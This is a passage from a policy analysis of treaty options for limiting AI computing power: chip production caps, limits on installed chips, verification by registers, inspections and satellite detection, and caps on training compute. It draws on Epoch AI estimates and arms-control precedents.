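Company accounts seem to offer a figure for d. In the early 2020s Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft extended the accounting life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, the National Law Review reports.

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the chips' real economic life was two or three years. He estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they observe chips remaining useful for that long. The dispute continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software could keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026),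 in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the accounting could be wrong even if old chips still work, and that chips that are replaced quickly may still have value.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of obsolescence. In the argument Fortune (2026) reports, a chip is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. That test suits investors but not a treaty, because an owner who will never recover the purchase price still gains by running the chip if the rent exceeds the running cost.

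Accounts sometimes record real retirements. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's disclosure that it decided in 2024 to retire some servers and network equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. Amazon attributed the decision to the pace of technology, especially in AI. But most changes in depreciation alter reported profits without taking machines out of use, so negotiators would need counts of retired chips to estimate d.

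### Would owners keep chips longer under a cap?

An annual production cap would almost certainly lead owners to retire old chips more slowly, because a shortage of new chips raises the rent on old ones and leaves fewer replacements to install.

This could cancel the cap's effect on the stock. In the first example, the Parties cut production from 4 million to 2 million chips a year and expected the stock to fall from 20 million to 10 million. If owners respond by keeping chips for ten years on average instead of five, d falls to 10% and the stock tends to 2 million ÷ 0.1, which is 20 million again. An average life of seven years would leave it at 14 million. In the fixed-life example, extending life from five years to eight delays every retirement by three years, so all 31 million chips would still be in service three years after production stops.

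The 2026 shortage of computing power is keeping old chips in use, and a treaty cap would make that shortage last. In August the cloud company CoreWeave announced a contract to supply computing power from A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, reports that demand for computing exceeds supply, so data centres are adding new chips alongside old ones and moving the old ones to less demanding work.

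Older chips use more energy for the same work, which puts some limit on how long they are worth running. When Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters on V100s, electricity at Chinese prices cost about 7 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), around 40 times as much as on Nvidia's newer B200. But one company was charging 88 cents per million tokens for a model of that size. Revenue from chips this old could therefore cover their electricity costs several times over, even before a cap raised prices. Nvidia's current software no longer supports the V100, which could push owners to retire it, but Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to serve models on it.

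Extending the life of chips uses extra energy and would probably make the remaining chips less reliable. It would also help less with training the largest models, for which developers prefer fast, well-connected chips. A cap might therefore slow frontier training more than one would expect from the number of chips. It is hard to say how much more, because the evidence on the A100 and V100 mostly concerns running finished models.

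### Faster chips under a fixed number

So far the model has treated every chip as equal. If the Parties cap the number of chips, total computing power can keep growing as faster chips replace slower ones.

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development, attributed a 1.35-fold annual increase in computing power to better chips and a 1.65-fold increase to making more of them. A cap on the number of chips made each year stops only the second increase. Suppose the 20 million installed chips in the first example are all H100s and each year's new chips are 35% faster than the previous year's. With production at 4 million a year, the number of installed chips stays the same, but after five years they have the computing power of 47 million H100s. With production halved to 2 million a year, the number of installed chips falls by a third in five years, while their total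 computing power rises by 35%.

Those figures may be too low. Epoch AI forecasts that the average chip Nvidia makes in 2026 will equal 3.9 H100s. If factories filled a quota of 4 million chips with that mix, they would add nearly 16 million H100-equivalents in one year. The market can also switch to newer chips quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 already earned most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. A cap on the number of chips would also encourage designers to put as much computing power as possible into each one, because every chip would count equally against the quota.

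If the Parties instead capped production at 4 million H100-equivalents a year, total computing power would stay at 20 million H100-equivalents however fast chips became. If chips improved by 35% a year, factories could make about 3 million chips in the first year and 900,000 in the fifth.

A performance cap is the better option, but it depends on the unit used to measure performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that a chip's real performance can differ from the peak speed used to calculate H100-equivalents. Designers would concentrate on whatever the unit leaves out, such as memory, connections between chips and energy use, making chips more useful without using up more of the quota. The Parties would have to revise the unit from time to time, and each revision would favour some manufacturers over others.

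### The case for a production cap

The argument for limiting production goes roughly like this:

1. Developers need large amounts of computing power to build the most dangerous AI systems.
2. A few factories make nearly all the chips, so inspectors can count output and governments can restrict it.
3. Chips leave service quickly enough for a limit on new ones to restrain the total in time.
4. The delay in AI development is worth the loss of other uses.

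Most writers on AI treaties accept that AI development needs computing power, though better training methods reduce that need over time. The strongest argument for limiting chip production is that few factories and suppliers are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, for this reason, governments could in the worst case halt production of new AI chips altogether. Limiting the use of chips would require monitoring at far more sites.

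In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues make one of the fullest cases for production quotas. They want to reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training and give regulators time to set up other safeguards. Countries would divide an international limit among their manufacturers, which would need a licence to produce above a set amount. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. Manufacturers would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the entries against factory output and shipments.

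The precedents cited for annual production caps are American quotas for controlled drugs, OPEC's coordination of oil output, and a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less. In each case, people use up most of the product soon after production. A quota on this year's pills limits this year's use because a patient takes each pill once, but an AI chip works for years, so a quota on this year's chips has little effect on this year's use. Refrigerators containing CFCs are a closer comparison, and in their case the delay between limiting production and reducing use lasted for decades.

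How quickly chips must leave service for a production cap to work depends on the Parties' aim. A cap could keep total computing power in 2030 far below its current trend even if chips last a long time. But to have less computing power in 2028 than in 2026, the Parties would have to stop nearly all production, and even then the stock would barely shrink.

### Existing chips and the division of new ones

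A production cap is a poor way to prevent a particular training run, because it doesn't limit the use of chips that companies already own. Twenty million H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation can perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a month, over 500 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. No company owns all of them, but the largest own enough for training runs much larger than any a cautious treaty would allow.

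The starting position also matters under an annual production cap. Phillips-Robins and Tan put American computing power at roughly ten times China's. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1, and each receives 1 new unit a year. If 20% of existing computing power is retired each year, the American lead falls to about 2.6-to-1 in three years, and both countries eventually approach 5 units. If the Parties instead divide new chips in proportion to existing ones, the lead stays at 10-to-1. The United States would resist equal shares, and China would resist a formula that kept it permanently behind. Negotiators could choose something in between, but any formula for dividing new chips also determines how quickly the gap closes.

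### Harmless uses

Because hospitals, universities and frontier developers use the same chips, a general cap raises the price for all of them. The companies training the largest models have the most money and would probably outbid the others, so the cap could price out harmless work first.

Governments could reserve part of the quota for approved uses, much as American drug regulators set quotas according to expected legitimate need. But the owner of a chip sold for medical research can later rent it to an AI developer. Reserving chips works only if someone checks how they are used after they are sold, and limiting production was attractive partly because it avoided such checks.

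Old chips would make up for some of the loss. Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s, which cost under $8,000 excluding the rest of the cluster, ran a small, 8-billion-parameter model 3.6 times as fast as a single B200 priced at $75,000. A university could do a good deal with such equipment if it had cheap electricity. Longer chip lives would therefore weaken the cap but also reduce its harm to ordinary users.

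Society would lose much more under a complete ban on new chips, because it would forgo whatever those chips could have done in permitted uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) considers a ban as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave no new chips to smuggle, but inspectors would still have to visit factories to make sure the factories were making only other kinds of chips. The paper's draft treaty would allow milder annual limits, with room to replace ageing chips.

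### Stockpiling before a cap

Buyers who expect a cap will try to get chips before it starts. In late 2024, Chinese firms bought high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect. Such early purchases can matter for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

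Delaying the cap leads to a larger stock of chips even if nobody hoards. In the fixed-life example, if talks take two years and output keeps doubling in the meantime, the stock when the cap begins is 124 million chips instead of 31 million. If the Parties then stopped all production, the stock would still stay above 31 million for more than four years.

When factories are already at full capacity, a rush of orders cannot raise world output much at once. It mostly changes who receives the chips, and a company or government that bids early may enter the treaty with a larger share. Over a year or two, though, higher prices would encourage manufacturers to build more capacity, and they would then press for a cap high enough to use it.

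The Montreal Protocol dealt with part of this problem by basing its limits on production in 1986, the year before the signing, so a factory could not get a larger quota by raising its output during the final talks. But a backdated baseline does not remove chips that buyers have already stockpiled. To offset those chips, negotiators could announce a starting date when talks open and deduct any output above the proposed cap after that date from later quotas. If the cap were 4 million H100-equivalents a year and factories made 10 million during a year of talks, the deduction would be 6 million, or a year and a half of production at the cap. Manufacturers might not believe the announcement, since talks often fail, and a company that limited its production would lose sales to competitors if no treaty followed.

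## Limiting installed chips

A limit on installed chips would cover the existing chips that a production cap does not, including any that buyers hoard during negotiations. It would also lengthen the time a Party needs for breakout. Counting installed chips would be a much bigger job than monitoring production, however, because inspectors can watch production at a few dozen factories, while the chips are spread across thousands of buildings.

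### What the limit would count

For each Party, the limit would require that at every moment

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + … ≤ L

where each n is the number of chips of one model that the treaty assigns to the Party, each w is the number of H100-equivalents that one such chip represents, and L is the Party's limit. A Party with a million H100s and a million A100s, which count as 0.32 each, has a stock of 1.32 million.

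Negotiators would have to define "installed". If it covers only chips in working machines, a Party can stockpile new ones and install them after it leaves the agreement. Even without stockpiling, many of the chips sold are not yet running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts all sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of those were running, and a limit on working chips would have missed the remaining fifth.

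The safest rule is probably to count a chip from when it passes its final factory test until inspectors see it destroyed. Idle, spare and warehoused chips would then count in full, and a chip in transit would count toward the sender's total until the receiver confirms its arrival. Broken chips would count too, although owners would object, because a reset or repair fixes many faults and an inspector cannot easily tell a dead chip from a working one that its owner claims is dead.

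Gaming cards are harder to limit. Inspectors could not count the cards in people's homes, but if the treaty exempted all gaming cards, companies would have a reason to fill data centres with them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of the H100's peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, though they expect such hardware to become more useful with training methods that need less communication between chips. As a compromise, the treaty could count gaming cards only at sites that hold more than, say, a hundred.

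A Party at its limit would have to remove old chips to add new ones. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 equals about 3.9 H100s, so a company that wanted one would have to destroy four H100s or sell them to another Party with room under its own limit. Chips sold to a country outside the treaty would have to keep counting toward the selling Party's limit. Otherwise Parties could sell their old chips to a friendly non-Party and rent them back.

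### Whose chips they are

The treaty could assign a chip to the country where it is, the country of its owner or the country of whoever controls what programs it runs. The choice greatly affects China's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the Chinese share by location since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. China relies more on slower chips, so this share rises to about 18% if every chip counts equally, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

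Smuggling explains part of the gap between 5% and 10%, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would count as Chinese under a control rule.

Companies within the United States also control chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI could use 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very few of them and rented most from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This doesn't affect a national limit, but a limit on each company would give very different results depending on whether the treaty counted rented chips toward the user's limit or the owner's.

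Location seems the best basis for a national limit. It is easier to inspect than ownership or control. It also fits the concern about breakout, because a government can seize the chips on its territory whoever owns them, and a foreign tenant loses access as soon as the host cuts the connection. Until then, the tenant can train whatever it likes, so a treaty that counted chips by location would still need a separate record of large tenants.

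### How many chips exist

The fullest public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how many chips the designers have sold and divides the total among buyers. It covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and goes back only to 2022. It also excludes the designers' unsold inventory, which a treaty would need to include.

The total through 2025 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten call this 20.2 million chips, but the number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents to named companies and attributes another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller firms and unidentified owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

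Researchers know much less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located 15% of them. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The share has since tripled. *Largest AI Data Center* gives 26% for the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44%, across 86 sites, for September. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

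So the 15% mostly reflected how few sites anyone had studied. But the later figures are not very reassuring either, because the researchers find most sites through company announcements, news reports and building permits, and then use satellite images to work out what is there. An owner who wanted to hide a site would avoid leaving most of those traces. Epoch AI also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) are missing from its list and could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

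### Declarations, registers and inspections

Verification would begin with each Party declaring all its sites and the number and model of chips at each. The Parties would then need a register that lists every chip by serial number and records its model, location, owner and history since leaving the factory. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

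A serial number on a label is easy to copy. A secret key inside the chip is a better check, because it lets the chip send a reply to a challenge that no other chip could produce. The timing of the reply also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the computer that sent the challenge. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, describes such checks in its *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, but cautions that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from present chips and fake a location.

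In-person inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors do not have to read every serial number, because a random sample will catch large discrepancies. If a Party declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000 (1%) of them elsewhere, an inspector who looks for 300 at random has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding them all. Counting is also less intrusive than monitoring what chips compute, since an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing any software. That would matter a good deal at military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work.

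Sampling cannot reveal chips that a Party never declared. To look for them, inspectors have to compare the chips factories made with the chips somebody can account for.

### A reconciliation with a 2% error

The comparison is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

Suppose the treaty takes effect with Epoch AI's total as the production figure, and the Parties submit the following returns. All figures except the first are invented.

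| Item | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made, according to sales records | 20.2 |
| Declared in data centres | 18.7 |
| Declared in storage or in transit | 0.9 |
| Destroyed, with proof | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.2 |

The inspectors can account for 99% of the chips. But if the production figure could be wrong by 2% in either direction, factories may have made up to 400,000 more or fewer chips than recorded, and the number of hidden chips could be anything from zero to 600,000. At 40% utilisation, 600,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, about sixteen times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The inspectors could not accuse anyone of hiding chips, but they also could not rule out a very large secret training run.

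An error of 2% is optimistic for outside estimates. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips that Google designs for itself ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one company's chips is larger than the error assumed here for the whole world. A 2% error also covers more chips as the stock grows. It would be 800,000 at a stock of 40 million, which the world will probably reach around the end of 2026.

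Serial numbers would help, because inspectors could compare lists instead of totals. They would have 200,000 particular chips to trace, each with a known model and first buyer, and could start by asking those buyers. This would work well for chips made after the register opened. Buyers of older chips may have resold them or thrown them away years ago, when nobody had to keep a record. Chips that a factory left out of its records would not be on the list.

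A smaller reconciliation has already been tried on one company, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Even with the manufacturer's help, a gap of more than a third at a single company leaves this much doubt, so a gap of 1% across the world will be very hard to interpret.

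Comparing two countries' customs records can help detect smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be roughly 100,000 chips at the prices in an American indictment over Supermicro servers. The comparison was possible only because Chinese customs recorded the imports, and a government that wanted to hide chips limited by a treaty would presumably stop publishing such figures.

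### Why hidden sites are the hardest to police

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, ensuring new chips go to those sites, and finding chips elsewhere. They ask how each job changes as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can do the first two chip by chip, so a lower threshold makes this work more expensive but doesn't change how it is done. To find hidden chips, inspectors have to recognise the building that houses them, which is harder at a lower threshold because a small data centre looks like any other building.

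Cooling is the main clue, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for three sizes of facility.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
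| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building this small stands out. A facility for 1,000 H100s has only the kind of rooftop equipment that a supermarket might have. Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A constant load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, though a smelter or a bitcoin mine may use as much, while 100 kilowatts is normal for a mid-sized business.

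The evidence that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a single researcher with public images.

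The limit may also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips, which would probably draw more than 10 MW. It expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. An owner trying to hide a data centre could also generate electricity on site or build next to a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

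Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. The proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a hidden site of that size would exceed the lowest limit in three days but would need more than eight years to exceed the highest. One proposal would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, which satellites cannot detect.

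A Party could also spread its hidden chips over many small sites. Sixty buildings with just under 10,000 chips each would hold nearly all of the 600,000 from the reconciliation above. Training one model across sixty sites is awkward, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to do it with little loss. They conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

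Inspectors therefore need both reconciliation and detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's chips might remain untraced after a serious effort, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If the Parties also tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to find only the chips that Parties had concealed at the start.

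### Battleships and missiles

States have limited stocks of weapons before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty listed by name the ships each navy could keep and defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. It did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so governments relied mostly on one another's notices and their own observations.

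START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, provided for inspectors. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads. The treaty counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, much as a chip treaty would assign H100-equivalents to each model of chip. American monitors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gate. When the Americans scrapped B-52 bombers, they cut them up and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. New START later lowered the limit to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, gave each one a unique identifier and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. MIRI suggests START as a model for inspectors who would visit data centres to count chips, check for tampering and install cameras.

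AI chips meet some of the conditions that made these treaties workable. Each chip can have its own identifier, as each missile did under New START. Few factories make the chips, so monitors could be stationed at the gates, as Americans were at Votkinsk. The Parties can also agree on conversion rates between chip models, although they would have to update the rates every year because chips improve so quickly.

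The differences between AI chips and weapons such as battleships and missiles are at least as important as the similarities. A battleship has no civilian use and belongs to a government, while private companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for ordinary business. Chips are also small and number in the millions, so a treaty can tolerate a much smaller percentage of hidden chips than of hidden missiles. A country that hid 1% of 700 missiles would gain seven, hardly enough to change the military balance. If it hid 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have 200,000, enough to perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month.

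Large data centres, like battleships and unlike chips, take a long time to build and are visible from space. Outsiders can estimate their capacity even in a rival country. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a very large new site but too rough to count chips. Negotiators could limit the number and size of large data centres rather than individual chips.

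If a treaty limited only data centres above 10 MW, companies would probably build many of 9 MW. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar effect. It did not limit how many warships a country could have of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and navies promptly built many cruisers of exactly that size. Some navies also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit, an excess that is hard to detect by looking at a ship from shore.

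Both precedents also ended badly. Japan, unhappy with its lower share, gave notice in 1934 and withdrew from the naval limits two years later. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When the limits ended, each side still had the weapons the treaty had let it keep.

### Fixing the ratio between American and Chinese stocks

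The Washington treaty set a ratio as well as totals, and some Americans want a ratio for chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that the United States should approve chip exports to China only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a target of about eight or nine to one, which would let American companies sell more. Both are proposals for American export policy, so neither requires China's consent.

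If A is the American stock, C the Chinese stock and r the required ratio, China may buy

A ÷ r − C

while the American stock stays the same. The formula is simple, but every chip by which officials underestimate C becomes an extra chip that China may buy. Smuggling makes C especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It compared two approaches, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. The approaches gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, so they broadly agree, but both involve guesses about how much smuggling escapes notice.

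The table applies the formula to the end of 2025. Its figure for the American stock is 14.5 million, or 72% of 20.2 million, because Epoch AI says that 72% of computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. Its figure for the Chinese stock starts from the 1.12 million that Chinese companies acquired legally or at home.

| Assumption about smuggling | Chinese stock | American lead | Allowed sales at 10 to 1 | Allowed sales at 8 to 1 |
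|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 million | 12.9 to 1 | 330,000 | 690,000 |
| Low estimate | 1.41 million | 10.3 to 1 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Median | 1.78 million | 8.1 to 1 | 0 | 30,000 |
| High estimate | 2.72 million | 5.3 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under Moolenaar's rule, Nvidia could sell China about 330,000 H200s or none, depending on which smuggling estimate officials believed. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the lead is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and Moolenaar's threshold falls within that range.

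Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that officials would also have to estimate how long chips last and how many Chinese factories produce, and public figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Moolenaar suggests a yearly estimate by the American intelligence agencies, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are well suited to commercial research. An error in a yearly estimate would also affect a full year of orders, and the chips sold because of it would keep working for years. They still think these problems can be solved, because officials can combine intelligence with industry sources and choose a cautious ratio if they are more worried about selling too many chips than too few.

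A ratio has two larger defects as a treaty term. First, it does not limit the total, because both countries can increase their stocks tenfold and keep the same ratio. The naval powers avoided this by also fixing tonnages. Second, China would have to accept a permanent limit of one-tenth of the American stock, when Japan abandoned even a limit of three-fifths of the American fleet. China might accept a ratio closer to equality, but the United States would then have to scrap chips or stop adding them while China caught up.

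## Limiting compute use

A Party that obeys a limit on installed chips can still use all its chips to train one very large model. A limit on compute use would forbid that training run and leave the chips free for other work. But compute use is harder to verify, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot tell by looking at them what they are computing.

### Three kinds of limit

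Negotiators could limit use in several ways:

- A ceiling per training run limits the operations that go into any one model.
- A budget limits all the computation a Party performs in a period, such as a year.
- A rule on kinds of work allows some activities and forbids others. It might let companies run existing models but not train new ones.

Suppose a Party has a million H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year. A budget of half that would still allow about sixty training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, if the Party used it for nothing else. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run would prevent any larger run but would not limit total compute use. A ban on training would stop runs of every size, including a hospital's training of a model that reads X-rays, unless negotiators wrote exceptions.

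The limits also differ in what inspectors need to know. They need only the total to check a budget. A rule on kinds of work requires them to tell training from other activity, but not to measure it precisely. They need the most information to check a ceiling per run, because they have to know which operations contributed to which model. A developer might train a model in stages, months apart, or have a large model write training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) lists distillation and further training of existing models among the ways around a compute threshold. Negotiators could make the ceiling cover all the training in a model's history, including that of any model that supplied its data, but inspectors would then need records going back years.

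### From chips to operations

Scher and colleagues use the formula for compute use (chips × rated speed × utilisation × time) to decide how many chips their draft treaty can leave unmonitored. They take 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The H100's rated speed at 8 bits is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the group performs

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

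The draft treaty would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24 FLOP. The owner of 16 unmonitored chips, running at a combined rate of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, would reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days and the ban threshold in two years.

The last column of the table gives times for a large data centre, which is much faster. It assumes 200,000 H100-equivalents because the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's first survey averaged about 190,000. All the times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

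| Operations (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 17 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 28 hours | 84 minutes |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 4 months | 6 days |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 3 years | 2 months |

A site with 200,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in an hour and a half. Inspectors who visited every few months would almost certainly miss it, so they would have to watch continuously or examine records afterwards.

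These times are shorter than the earlier ones, which assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues would count the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching number formats.

### The Miotti and Wasil draft and later thresholds

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to create a global compute cap. Parties would regulate AI systems that took more than 10^21 FLOP to develop and prohibit those that took more than 10^24. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, because the drafters expected dangerous systems to need less computation over time. A new international agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

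The draft prohibited possessing and using such systems as well as developing them. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would have had a model trained with 38 times the compute limit. The draft also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Under a literal reading, a developer who trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, as most do, would have performed very few FLOP.

The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislators do. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that both this order and the EU's threshold of 10^25 relied on developers' own figures.

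Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense for a law meant to single out the few largest models, because developers use more computation every year. Negotiators who wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower their threshold instead.

### Is training compute close to the danger?

One argument for limiting compute use is that a large training run may produce a dangerous model, while idle chips harm nobody. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead because negotiators can define it and inspectors can measure it.

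Compute use becomes a worse proxy for AI capability as training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median factor of about 10, but its estimates range from 2 to 400 and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

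If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years. The 16 H100s could then train it in nine days instead of two years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, they could train it in about a week two years from now.

Even so, a fixed ceiling would slow progress considerably. Developers of the largest models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined increase is 15-fold, and a ceiling would leave only the threefold gain from methods. If capability rises with the logarithm of the combined figure, progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace (log 3 ÷ log 15). If methods improve between twofold and sixfold a year, the result ranges from 30% to 53%.

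Efficiency gains might slow under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from the growing scale of training rather than from a long series of inventions. An experiment on small models is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest size, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, just below the usual range. These runs were far below a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about models trained near it.

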